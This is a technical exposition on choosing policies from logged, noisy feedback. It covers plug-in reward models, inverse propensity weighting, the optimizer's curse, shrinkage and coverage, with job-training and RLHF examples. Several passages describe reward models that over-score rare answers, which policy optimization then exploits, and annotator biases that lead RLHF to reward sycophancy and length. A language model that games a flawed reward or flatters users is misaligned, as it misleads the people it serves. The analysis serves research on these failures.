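# Fitted reward models, debiased estimators and pessimism in choosing a policy from noisy feedback

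## Learning a policy from recorded, noisy feedback

Policy learning from recorded feedback means choosing a rule for future decisions using data produced under an earlier rule. For example, a hospital has records of which patients received which drug and how they fared, and a company that trains a language model has answers that people have compared. Both want a better rule than the old one, but testing every candidate on real people would be slow, expensive or, in medicine, unethical. Econometricians call this problem treatment choice, and computer scientists call it offline contextual bandits. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on people's judgments, is also an instance of it.

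The most direct approach, the *plug-in method*, is to fit a *reward model*, which predicts how good each action is in each situation, and then adopt the policy that scores highest under it. Searching for the highest score tends to find actions whose scores are too high, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Proposed remedies include doubly robust estimators, which correct the reward model using its errors on the data; methods that try to undo distortions in the labels; and pessimistic methods, which lower the scores of options with little data.

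### Situations, actions and value

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, set the problem out in a form that fits most applications. A situation $x$ arises, someone takes an action $a$, and a numerical reward $r$ follows. The *logging policy* $\mu$ is the rule that produced the records, and $\mu(a \mid x)$, the *propensity*, is the probability with which it took action $a$ in situation $x$. A candidate policy $\pi$ likewise gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, which may be 0 or 1. Write $r^*(x,a)$ for the true average reward of action $a$ in situation $x$. The *value* of a policy is the average reward that would follow from using it:

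$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r^*(x,a) \Big].$$

The search runs over a *policy class* $\Pi$, the set of rules that the decision maker is willing to consider, and ends in some choice $\hat\pi$. *Regret* is the value lost by that choice:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi).$$

Regret compares the learned rule with the best rule in the class. If the class is narrow, regret can therefore be low even when rules outside the class have much higher value.

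A job-training programme serves as the running example. The National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, an American experiment, randomly selected which applicants could receive training, job-search help and other services for 18 months. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, used data on 11,204 adults from the study, two thirds of whom had received an offer. The situation $x$ is a person's years of education and earnings in the year before. The reward is earnings over the next 30 months. One version subtracts $774, the average cost of the services, for each person assigned to the programme. The action is the offer of training rather than the training itself, because a government decides who is eligible, and many eligible people don't take part. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) puts participation among those with an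 offer at 65%.

Kitagawa and Tetenov consider a class of "quadrant" rules, which offer training to everyone whose education and earnings are each above (or below) a threshold. They leave out race, gender and age because policy makers usually cannot use them, even though the effect of training may vary with them. Defining a policy's value as an average is also a choice. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026), which uses the same experiment, replaces the average with a criterion that penalizes income inequality.

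The other running case is a language model. Here $x$ is a prompt, $a$ is a whole answer, and the policy is the model itself, since a language model is a probability distribution over answers given a prompt. The logging policy is usually the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before training on preferences. But Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that the answers sometimes come from a different model or a mixture of several, and then nobody knows the propensities exactly. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, so nobody observes a numerical reward.

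In both cases, feedback exists only for actions that someone took. The records contain a person's earnings either after an offer or without one, never both. Far more feedback is missing for a language model, because the data hold only a couple of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt.

### Two ways to estimate a value

The plug-in estimator fills the gap with predictions. It needs a fitted reward model $\hat r$, and it averages the predicted reward of whatever the candidate policy would do in each of the $n$ recorded situations:

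$$\hat V_{\text{plug-in}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\, \hat r(x_i,a).$$

The statistical literature also calls this the direct method or, as *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) notes, regression adjustment. The estimate is accurate if $\hat r$ is accurate for the actions that $\pi$ would take, but accuracy on average over the records is not enough. Dudík and colleagues observe that an analyst typically fits $\hat r$ without knowing $\pi$, so the fit may be good for actions the logging policy often took and poor for those $\pi$ would take.

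Inverse propensity weighting does without a reward model. It takes the rewards that people did record and reweights them:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

The weighting works because it cancels the logging policy's probabilities. In situation $x$ the logging policy took action $a$ with probability $\mu(a \mid x)$, so the expected contribution of that action is $\mu(a \mid x) \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)} \cdot r^*(x,a) = \pi(a \mid x)\, r^*(x,a)$, which is its term in $V(\pi)$.

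To evaluate the rule "make an offer to everyone with less than twelve years of education" on the job-training data, the estimator gives weight $1/(2/3) = 1.5$ to each person below the threshold who received an offer and $1/(1/3) = 3$ to each person at or above it who received none. Everyone whose actual assignment differed from the rule gets weight zero. The estimate is an average over the people whose assignment happened to match the rule, weighted to represent everyone.

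The method needs correct propensities and *coverage*, which means that wherever $\pi$ might take an action, $\mu$ must have had some chance of taking it. Wrong propensities can cause large errors. California's GAIN programme, another scheme to move people from welfare into work, also assigned places at random, but the probability of getting a place varied by county from 0.50 to 0.86, and incomes differed between counties too. Athey and Wager (2018), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, pooled 19,170 people from four counties. Comparing those with and without a place, while ignoring the unequal probabilities, gives an effect of $208 a quarter. Using the true county propensities gives $146. Using propensities and outcomes estimated from people's other recorded characteristics gives $141, so in this instance the records held enough information to correct most of the error.

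*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) describes ratings of online texts by readers who choose what they read. People who use hate speech are more likely to open hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on those ratings could learn that hateful text pleases readers in general. If the records omit whatever drives both the choice and the rating, neither estimator can remove the bias, but randomly assigning texts to annotators can.

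Even when the propensities are exactly right, the weights can be very large. Suppose a candidate language model makes every token (word fragment) of a 200-token answer 5% more probable than the reference policy did. The weight on that answer is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. The estimate is still correct on average, but it depends mostly on a handful of records.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

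Comparisons need one more ingredient, a *link function* that turns a difference in reward into the probability that one answer beats the other. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a_1) - r^*(x,a_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time.

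Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, review the usual pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, sample pairs of answers from it, and have people pick a winner $a_w$ over a loser $a_l$ in each pair. They then fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means making the sum of $\log \sigma(\hat r(x,a_w) - \hat r(x,a_l))$ over all pairs as large as possible. In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to solve

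$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, a \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's answers. It penalises moving away from the reference policy, with weight $\beta$. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model had training data, and it preserves some variety in the answers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) still describes this as a widely used template, in which the reference policy is a strong baseline that encodes prior knowledge and safe behaviour.

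Apart from that charge, this is the plug-in method: fit $\hat r$, take it as the truth, maximize. The exact solution makes the dependence on $\hat r$ plain:

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(x,a)/\beta\big).$$

Errors in the reward affect the policy's probabilities exponentially. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring an answer 0.5 too high makes it $e^5$, or about 148, times more likely relative to other answers than it should be.

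Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the last formula for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. Training then fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Noise, misspecification and distortion

The feedback behind all of these formulas can go wrong in different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For numerical feedback it helps to write

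$$r = r^*(x,a) + b(x,a) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise that averages to zero and $b$ is a systematic distortion. *Misspecification* is a separate matter: it means that the family of functions from which the analyst picks $\hat r$ contains nothing that matches the truth.

Preference labels contain a lot of random noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 58.6% of those where they had first reported a slight preference. The sample is tiny, but it indicates the rough size of the noise. Ignoring ties, we would expect 68% agreement if people picked their usual favourite four times in five ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$), which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4 in the Bradley-Terry model. The model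 includes this kind of noise and uses it to estimate the size of the gap, and more data average it out.

Disagreement between people is harder to classify. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels. Some of the disagreement is surely noise, but some may reflect stable differences in taste, in which case a single reward function cannot fit everyone. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found substantial disagreement between crowdworkers and screened experts who annotated the same items, though both groups' labels ranked six language models in the same order. That agreement on rankings is only weak reassurance for reward modelling, because rankings average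 over items and a reward model has to get individual items right.

A single reward function for people who want different things is already misspecified, and the Bradley-Terry model adds other misspecifications. It implies that preferences are transitive (if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C), and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that human choices often violate this. The job-training data show how a wrong functional form might change a decision. A linear regression of earnings on education and past earnings predicts that everyone benefits, and that people with higher past earnings benefit more. When Kitagawa and Tetenov instead searched for the linear rule with the highest inverse-propensity estimate of value, they got one that favours people with lower past earnings. Both rules are linear in the same two variables, and they would coincide in large samples if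 the regression were correctly specified. If it is misspecified, its rule can stay suboptimal however large the sample.

Distortion is systematic when annotators reliably reward something other than quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets, and that annotators favour answers that flatter the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the bias towards flattery, which favours whichever side of a debate the user has taken. A dataset with prompts from both sides therefore does not cancel it, and the reward model can still learn that agreement is good.

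In practice, careless voting may produce both noise and distortion. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing language models, reports that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully, or may go by length, tone and formatting. Careless votes add noise if they are random and distortion if they favour the longer answer. The paper also reports that a bias towards a certain style is hard to separate from a genuine liking for it.

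More data does not remove $b$. As records accumulate, a flexible reward model converges on $r^* + b$, and inverse propensity weighting converges on a policy's value under $r^* + b$ rather than under $r^*$.

### Choosing well and reporting truthfully

Someone with a fitted reward model may want to choose a good policy or to report accurately how good the chosen policy is. A model can be good enough for the first goal but not the second. For example, a model that overestimates every reward by 10 leads to the same choice as an accurate model, but overstates the chosen policy's value by 10. Athey and Wager, discussing Kitagawa and Tetenov's result, note that one can reliably find a policy close to the best in its class without an accurate model of all the causal effects.

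Comparisons of answers can determine which answer to give, but they contain no information about whether the better of two answers is good. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. One can therefore truthfully report only relative results, such as the probability that the new model's answer beats one from the reference policy.

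The size of a rule's estimated gain matters for a public programme, because the government could also decide to make no offers. Kitagawa and Tetenov estimate that, after the $774 cost, the linear rule with the highest estimated gain yields $712 more per member of the population than offering training to nobody. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $107 to a gain of $1,532, so even this rule may lose money. A more flexible plug-in rule, based on kernel regressions, has a larger estimated gain of $1,257, for which they give no interval. They used the same people's outcomes to fit the rule and to estimate its gain, so some of that gain may come from chance variation that the regressions fitted as an effect.

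## How taking the maximum amplifies error

The estimated gain of a chosen rule tends to be too high even when the estimate for each rule is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and traced it to selection. Rules with high estimates are more likely to be chosen, and estimates are more often high when their errors are positive.

### Disappointment with unbiased estimates

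Suppose a decision maker compares $n$ options, which could be drugs, eligibility rules or answers to a prompt. Option $i$ has true value $v_i$ and estimate $\hat v_i = v_i + e_i$, where the error $e_i$ averages zero. Let $\hat\imath$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i^*$ the option with the highest true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

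$$\hat v_{\hat\imath} - v_{\hat\imath} \;\ge\; \hat v_{\hat\imath} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*}.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than $i^*$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $\hat\imath$. The last expression is the error of one fixed option, so its average is zero. The first expression, the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, therefore cannot have a negative average. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the highest estimate exceeds the highest true value on average unless every truly best option is certain to have the highest estimate.

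Smith and Winkler calculated this *expected disappointment* in a simple case. Three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It then grows slowly, to about 3.2 with a thousand options and about 4.9 with a million.

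Disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option is then chosen more often. The 2006 paper overstated how fast it shrinks, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

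Disappointment is different from regret. When all three options are worth zero, the choice cannot be wrong, so regret is zero even though disappointment is at its largest. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two with an identity:

$$\underbrace{\hat v_{\hat\imath} - v_{\hat\imath}}_{\text{disappointment}} = \underbrace{\hat v_{\hat\imath} - v_{i^*}}_{\text{excess over the best true value}} + \underbrace{v_{i^*} - v_{\hat\imath}}_{\text{regret}}.$$

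With normal errors, the expected regret from choosing between two options has a closed form. If the true values differ by $\Delta$ and the difference between the estimates has standard deviation $s$, the expected regret is $\Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This never exceeds about $0.17s$, because mistakes are small when the options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. Random noise in a comparison of two options therefore does fairly little harm to the decision, however much it affects the forecast.

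### Which errors change the choice

An error common to all options, as in a reward model that scores everything 10 too high, has no effect on the choice. More generally, the chosen option has the higher estimate, $v_{\hat\imath} + e_{\hat\imath} \ge v_{i^*} + e_{i^*}$, and rearranging gives

$$v_{i^*} - v_{\hat\imath} \;\le\; e_{\hat\imath} - e_{i^*}.$$

Only the difference between the two errors can cause regret.

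Shared errors also reduce average disappointment. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because only one of the two needs to be too high. If the errors always coincide, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, so its average error is zero.

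Errors of unequal size can do much more damage. Suppose one option is worth 0.6 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.05, while nine other options are each worth 0.5 and their estimates have standard errors of 0.25. All ten estimates are unbiased and independent. The highest of nine standard normal draws averages about 1.48, so the highest of the nine noisy estimates averages $0.5 + 0.25 \times 1.48 \approx 0.87$. The estimate for the best option is rarely above 0.7, so the plug-in rule picks one of the nine worse options about 97% of the time. The chosen option's estimate averages about 0.87, but its true value averages about 0.50. By Berman and colleagues' identity, this disappointment of 0.37 is the sum of the estimate's excess of 0.27 over the best true value and a regret of 0.10.

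Choosing an option at random would find the best one 10% of the time, against 3% for the plug-in rule. The plug-in rule does this poorly as much because the errors are unequal as because they are large. If all ten estimates had a standard error of 0.25, the rule would choose the best option about 18% of the time, because that option too would sometimes get a lucky high estimate. So measuring the best option more precisely, but not the others, makes the choice worse.

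Recorded feedback tends to produce this pattern because a logging policy takes some actions often and others seldom. An action with one twenty-fifth as many records would have a standard error of 0.25 instead of 0.05. More records would solve the problem here. With a hundred times as many for every option, the standard errors would fall to 0.005 and 0.025, and the best option would have the highest estimate almost every time.

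### Error that more records do not remove

More records do not fix a misspecified model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that choosing the policy with the highest predicted reward can turn the resulting errors into arbitrarily large imaginary gains, even if the model predicts accurately on held-out records. Using half of the data to fit a model that chooses the policy and the other half to fit a model that evaluates it doesn't help, because both models can have the same bias. In the paper's simulation of refugee placement, where no policy could beat random assignment, the gains estimated with fitted models were still around 60%.

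How wrong such a model can be about a policy depends on how far the policy's actions differ from the recorded ones. Write $\delta(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - r^*(x,a)$ for the error of the reward model, and $\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\delta^2]$ for its mean squared error over actions that the logging policy takes. The *coverage coefficient* of a policy is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

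The coverage coefficient is the mean square of the weights that inverse propensity weighting uses. It equals 1 when the policy matches the logging policy and grows as the two diverge, so a low coefficient means good coverage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the coefficient is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

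To bound the average error under $\pi$, first rewrite it as a weighted average over logged actions, then apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]\big| = \left|\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,\delta\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\delta^2]} = \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

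If $\pi$ takes actions that $\mu$ never takes, the bound is infinite.

*Bias amplification* is the ratio of a policy's average reward error to the root mean squared error on logged actions:

$$A(\pi) = \frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]\big|}{\varepsilon} \le \sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

In the job-training experiment, each person had a two-thirds chance of being offered training. A rule that offers training to everyone therefore has a coverage coefficient of $1/(2/3) = 1.5$, a rule that offers it to nobody has a coefficient of 3, and every other rule has a coefficient of at most 3. Bias amplification therefore cannot exceed $\sqrt 3$, or about 1.7. But if a language model always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is 10,000, and the error can be 100 times its root mean square on the records.

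### Why the search moves towards poor coverage

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a search picks the wrong answer. A prompt has three possible answers, which the reference policy gives 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the fitted reward includes a spurious component that ranks the rare answer highest.

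To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the reward model is exact for the two common answers and scores the rare one at 1.0, which is 0.6 too high. The rare answer makes up 2% of the reference policy's answers, so the mean squared error is only $0.02 \times 0.6^2 = 0.0072$, and its root is 0.085. The correlation between fitted and true reward across these answers is 0.85, so an analyst who checked the model on them would probably be satisfied.

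Now train a policy on this reward with the usual KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

| Policy | Share of rare answer | True value | Coverage coefficient | Average overestimate | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.74 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.1$ | 10% | 0.84 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.02$ | 86% | 0.47 | 36.9 | 0.51 | 6.1 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0.40 | 50.0 | 0.60 | 7.1 |

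Mild optimization helps, mainly because it shifts probability from the second answer to the first. Stronger optimization moves almost all the probability to the rare answer, and the true value falls well below its starting point. In the last row the amplification equals $\sqrt{50}$, the largest value the inequality permits.

The model is likely to have a large error on the rare answer because the fit barely depends on it. An error of size $\delta$ on an answer with probability $\mu$ adds only $\mu\delta^2$ to the mean squared error, so a model with root mean squared error $\varepsilon$ can be wrong by as much as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\mu}$ on that answer. For a 2% answer, this is about seven times $\varepsilon$. Rare answers also have few records, so their estimates are noisy, like those of the nine noisy options above. Searching for the highest score then selects rare answers whose errors happen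 to be positive. Those with equally large negative errors are not selected, so they do no comparable harm unless one of them was the best answer.

Concentration by itself also raises the coefficient. A policy that always takes the same action in a given situation has a coefficient equal to the average of $1/\mu(a \mid x)$ over the actions it takes. When there are many possible actions, $1/\mu(a \mid x)$ is large for most of them.

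The same reasoning bounds the regret of the plug-in method. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as the best policy $\pi^*$ under the fitted reward, so, leaving aside sampling error in the situations,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\delta] \le \Big(\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} + \sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\Big)\,\varepsilon.$$

Nobody knows $\hat\pi$ in advance, so a guarantee for the plug-in method has to allow for the worst-covered policy in the class. Methods that penalize uncertainty aim to remove the term in $C(\hat\pi)$, but the other term is harder to avoid. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for $C \ge 16$, any method that works from a reference policy and a fitted reward has, on some problems, regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ against a policy with coefficient at most $C$. Such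 a method therefore can't be sure of finding good answers that the records hardly cover.

These are worst cases, so a large coefficient does not necessarily mean a large error. A model that extrapolates well will have low bias amplification even far from the data, but one cannot tell from the records whether a model does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, counts characterizing this amplification among the field's most important open problems.

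### Why debiasing is not enough

Replacing the fitted reward with an estimator that is unbiased for every policy, such as inverse propensity weighting with correct propensities, removes $\delta$ but not the optimizer's curse. The curse occurred in the ten-option example even though every estimate there was unbiased.

Unbiasedness for a fixed policy means that its estimate is right on average over all the datasets that might have arisen. Selection changes which datasets count. The average estimate for the chosen policy is

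$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)\big] = \sum_{\pi} P(\hat\pi = \pi)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\pi) \,\big|\, \hat\pi = \pi\big],$$

and each term includes only the datasets in which that policy came first. With three options worth zero, any one of them has an estimate that averages 0 over all datasets. Over the third of the datasets in which it wins, its estimate averages 0.85, and over the rest it averages −0.42.

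Taking the maximum also makes confidence intervals unreliable. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) points out that the standard interval for a fixed option loses its stated coverage (how often it contains the true value) when an analyst applies it to the option with the highest estimate. With ten equally good options and independent normal errors, a 95% interval around the highest estimate contains that option's true value only 78% of the time.

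Van Hasselt cites proofs that, for normally distributed estimates and some other kinds, no estimator of the highest true value is unbiased in every case. This is because the highest true value has a kink where two options are equal, whereas the average of any reasonable estimator varies smoothly. Choosing an option on one part of the data and evaluating it on another prevents overestimates of the maximum but tends to underestimate it, because the chosen option is sometimes not the best. Van Hasselt describes an artificial classification problem with a true error rate of 50%. Reporting the best result among many settings gave an estimated error rate of 41.7%, and a cross-validated version gave 54.2%.

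A less biased forecast does not necessarily lead to a better choice. If an analyst estimates the winner's expected overstatement and subtracts it afterwards, the choice stays the same. Berman and colleagues confirm that such corrections leave regret unchanged. Debiasing the inputs to the choice can reduce regret by removing systematic errors that differ between options, but the weights it relies on add noise, which strengthens the winner's curse. Whether debiasing helps depends on the relative size of these two effects.

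### Shrinking the estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy changes the numbers before the choice. Their recipe, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, starts from a prior distribution for the true values and a description of how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines these with the data, and the decision maker ranks the options by their posterior means. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and estimate $i$ has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the posterior mean is

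$$\tilde v_i = \alpha_i \hat v_i + (1 - \alpha_i)\, m, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}.$$

The posterior mean is almost the same as the original estimate when that estimate is precise, and most of the way to the prior mean when it is noisy. Using posterior means removes the expected disappointment because they are already conditional on all the estimates. Those estimates determine which option wins, so learning the winner adds no information that could lower its expected value.

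In the ten-option example, with a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the precise estimate keeps 80% of its distance from the prior mean and the noisy ones keep 14%. The best option then scores 0.58 on average, while the highest of the other nine averages 0.55. The best option is chosen about 74% of the time, up from 3%.

If all the estimates had equal standard errors, shrinking them towards a common mean would preserve their order. The forecast for the highest-ranked policy would be lower, but the same policy would be chosen.

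Shrinkage depends on the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the prior is supposed to come from. Suppose the decision maker in the ten-option example is too hopeful and sets the prior mean at 0.8. Shrinkage then raises the noisy options' estimates to about 0.76 on average but the best option's estimate only to 0.64, so the rule picks wrongly almost every time. Shrinkage penalizes uncertainty only for options whose estimates lie above the prior mean, whereas a lower confidence bound lowers the estimate of every uncertain option. Bastani and colleagues show a related failure of ridge regression, a method that shrinks a model's coefficients towards zero. The shrinkage causes little error on the historical data, but the error can become arbitrarily large under a policy that takes different actions.

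One can estimate the prior from the options, using the average of their estimates as $m$ and the variance of those estimates, minus the part due to noise, as $\tau^2$. Berman and colleagues find this most useful when there are many options that plausibly come from a common distribution. With few options, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is itself noisy, and an option that is truly far better than the rest gets marked down too much.

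The formula also assumes that each estimate is unbiased given the true value and that $\sigma_i$ captures all of its error. A standard error computed from the records measures random noise but not misspecification. As records accumulate, $\sigma_i$ falls towards zero, $\alpha_i$ rises towards 1 and the shrinkage disappears, but the systematic error remains. With enough data, the rare answer that the reward model scores at 1.0 would keep its score and still beat the answer that is truly worth 0.9.

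## Maximizing the fitted reward directly

A systematic error that remains even with unlimited data does no harm if it leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. Suppose a training programme changes the earnings of three equally large groups, with 8, 12 and 16 years of education, by −\$1,000, −\$1,000 and +\$1,500. With unlimited data, a linear regression of the effect on education predicts −\$1,417, −\$167 and +\$1,083. Every prediction is off by more than \$400, but all three have the right sign. The plug-in rule therefore offers the programme only to the third group, which is the best possible policy.

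### Near-ties and the margin condition

Write $\tau(x)$ for the true effect of an offer on people in situation $x$, and $\hat\tau(x)$ for its estimate. If a rule makes an offer to a share $\pi(x)$ of them, its regret in that situation is

$$\tau(x)\,\big[\mathbf 1\{\tau(x) \ge 0\} - \pi(x)\big],$$

a formula that Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, apply to the job-training data. The plug-in rule makes an offer to everyone with $\hat\tau(x) > 0$ and to nobody else. Its regret is therefore zero where the estimate has the right sign and $|\tau(x)|$ where it has the wrong one. To flip the sign, an error has to be at least as large as the effect itself. Small errors can do this only where the two actions are almost equally good, and a wrong choice costs little there.

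The argument extends to any number of actions. As the previous section showed, the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most the difference between their two errors. If no prediction is off by more than $\varepsilon$, that is at most $2\varepsilon$. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap between the best and the next-best action. A wrong choice costs at least $\Delta(x)$, so it can happen only where $\Delta(x) \le 2\varepsilon$. If the policy is free to take any action in any situation,

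$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon \cdot P\big(0 < \Delta(x) \le 2\varepsilon\big).$$

The *margin condition* limits how common near-ties are. For some constants $c$ and $\alpha \ge 0$, and for every $t > 0$,

$$P\big(0 < \Delta(x) \le t\big) \le c\,t^{\alpha}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \text{Regret} \le c\,(2\varepsilon)^{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the condition always holds and regret is proportional to the error. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the width of the window halves the share of near-ties, and regret falls with the square of the error. Suppose the effects of an offer are spread evenly between −\$2,000 and +\$2,000 and no estimated effect is off by more than \$200. At most 10% of people can get the wrong decision, and each loses at most \$200, so average regret is at most \$20. Halving the error lowers the limit to \$5.

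Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, show that $\alpha = 1$ is typical when situations vary continuously. With a finite number of distinct groups, there is a smallest gap, and regret is zero once the errors are too small to close it. In the opening example, any regression that estimates all three effects to within \$1,000 leads to the best policy. Exact ties do not violate the condition, because either action is right.

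These bounds need $\varepsilon$ to bound the model's error for every situation and every action. In the previous section's example of three answers, the best answer led the next by 0.3, so a model with all its errors below 0.15 would have chosen correctly. The model's root mean squared error was only 0.085, but its error on the rare answer was 0.6. The margin condition also helps little when a language model chooses among whole answers. The second-best answer may differ from the best by one word, so near-ties are everywhere, $\alpha$ is close to 0, and the bound goes back to $2\varepsilon$.

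*Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (Luedtke and Chambaz, 2017) states the result for treatment policies with two actions, and also gives a weaker version that needs only a small average error. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the root mean squared error of the estimated effect and let $t$ be any positive cut-off. People whose effects are smaller than $t$ in absolute value contribute at most $c\,t^{1+\alpha}$ to regret. For people with larger effects, the estimate has the wrong sign only if its error exceeds $t$, so they contribute at most $\bar\varepsilon^2/t$ in total. Balancing the two bounds gives regret of order $\bar\varepsilon^{\,2(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 1$ the exponent is 4/3, compared with 2 when the error is small everywhere.

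### Fitting for accuracy or for decisions

Least squares penalizes every prediction error, including those that don't affect any decision. Many researchers therefore prefer *integrated optimization*, which picks the model whose decisions would have performed best on the records, even if its predictions are poor. Hu and colleagues found that when the model is correctly specified, the plug-in method can have much lower regret than integrated optimization.

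Their simplest example has one unknown parameter. The situation $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the decision $z$ can be any number in the same range. The cost is $Yz$, where $Y$ equals $x$ plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best decision is therefore −1 when $x$ is positive and +1 when it is negative. The analyst knows that $Y$ averages $x - \theta$ for some $\theta$, but not that $\theta = 0$. Acting on a particular $\theta$ means switching decisions at $x = \theta$ instead of at zero. If $\theta$ is positive, every $x$ between 0 and $\theta$ gets the wrong decision, at an extra cost of $2x$. The density of $x$ is ½, so

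$$\text{Regret} = \int_0^{\theta} 2x \cdot \tfrac12 \, dx = \tfrac12\theta^2.$$

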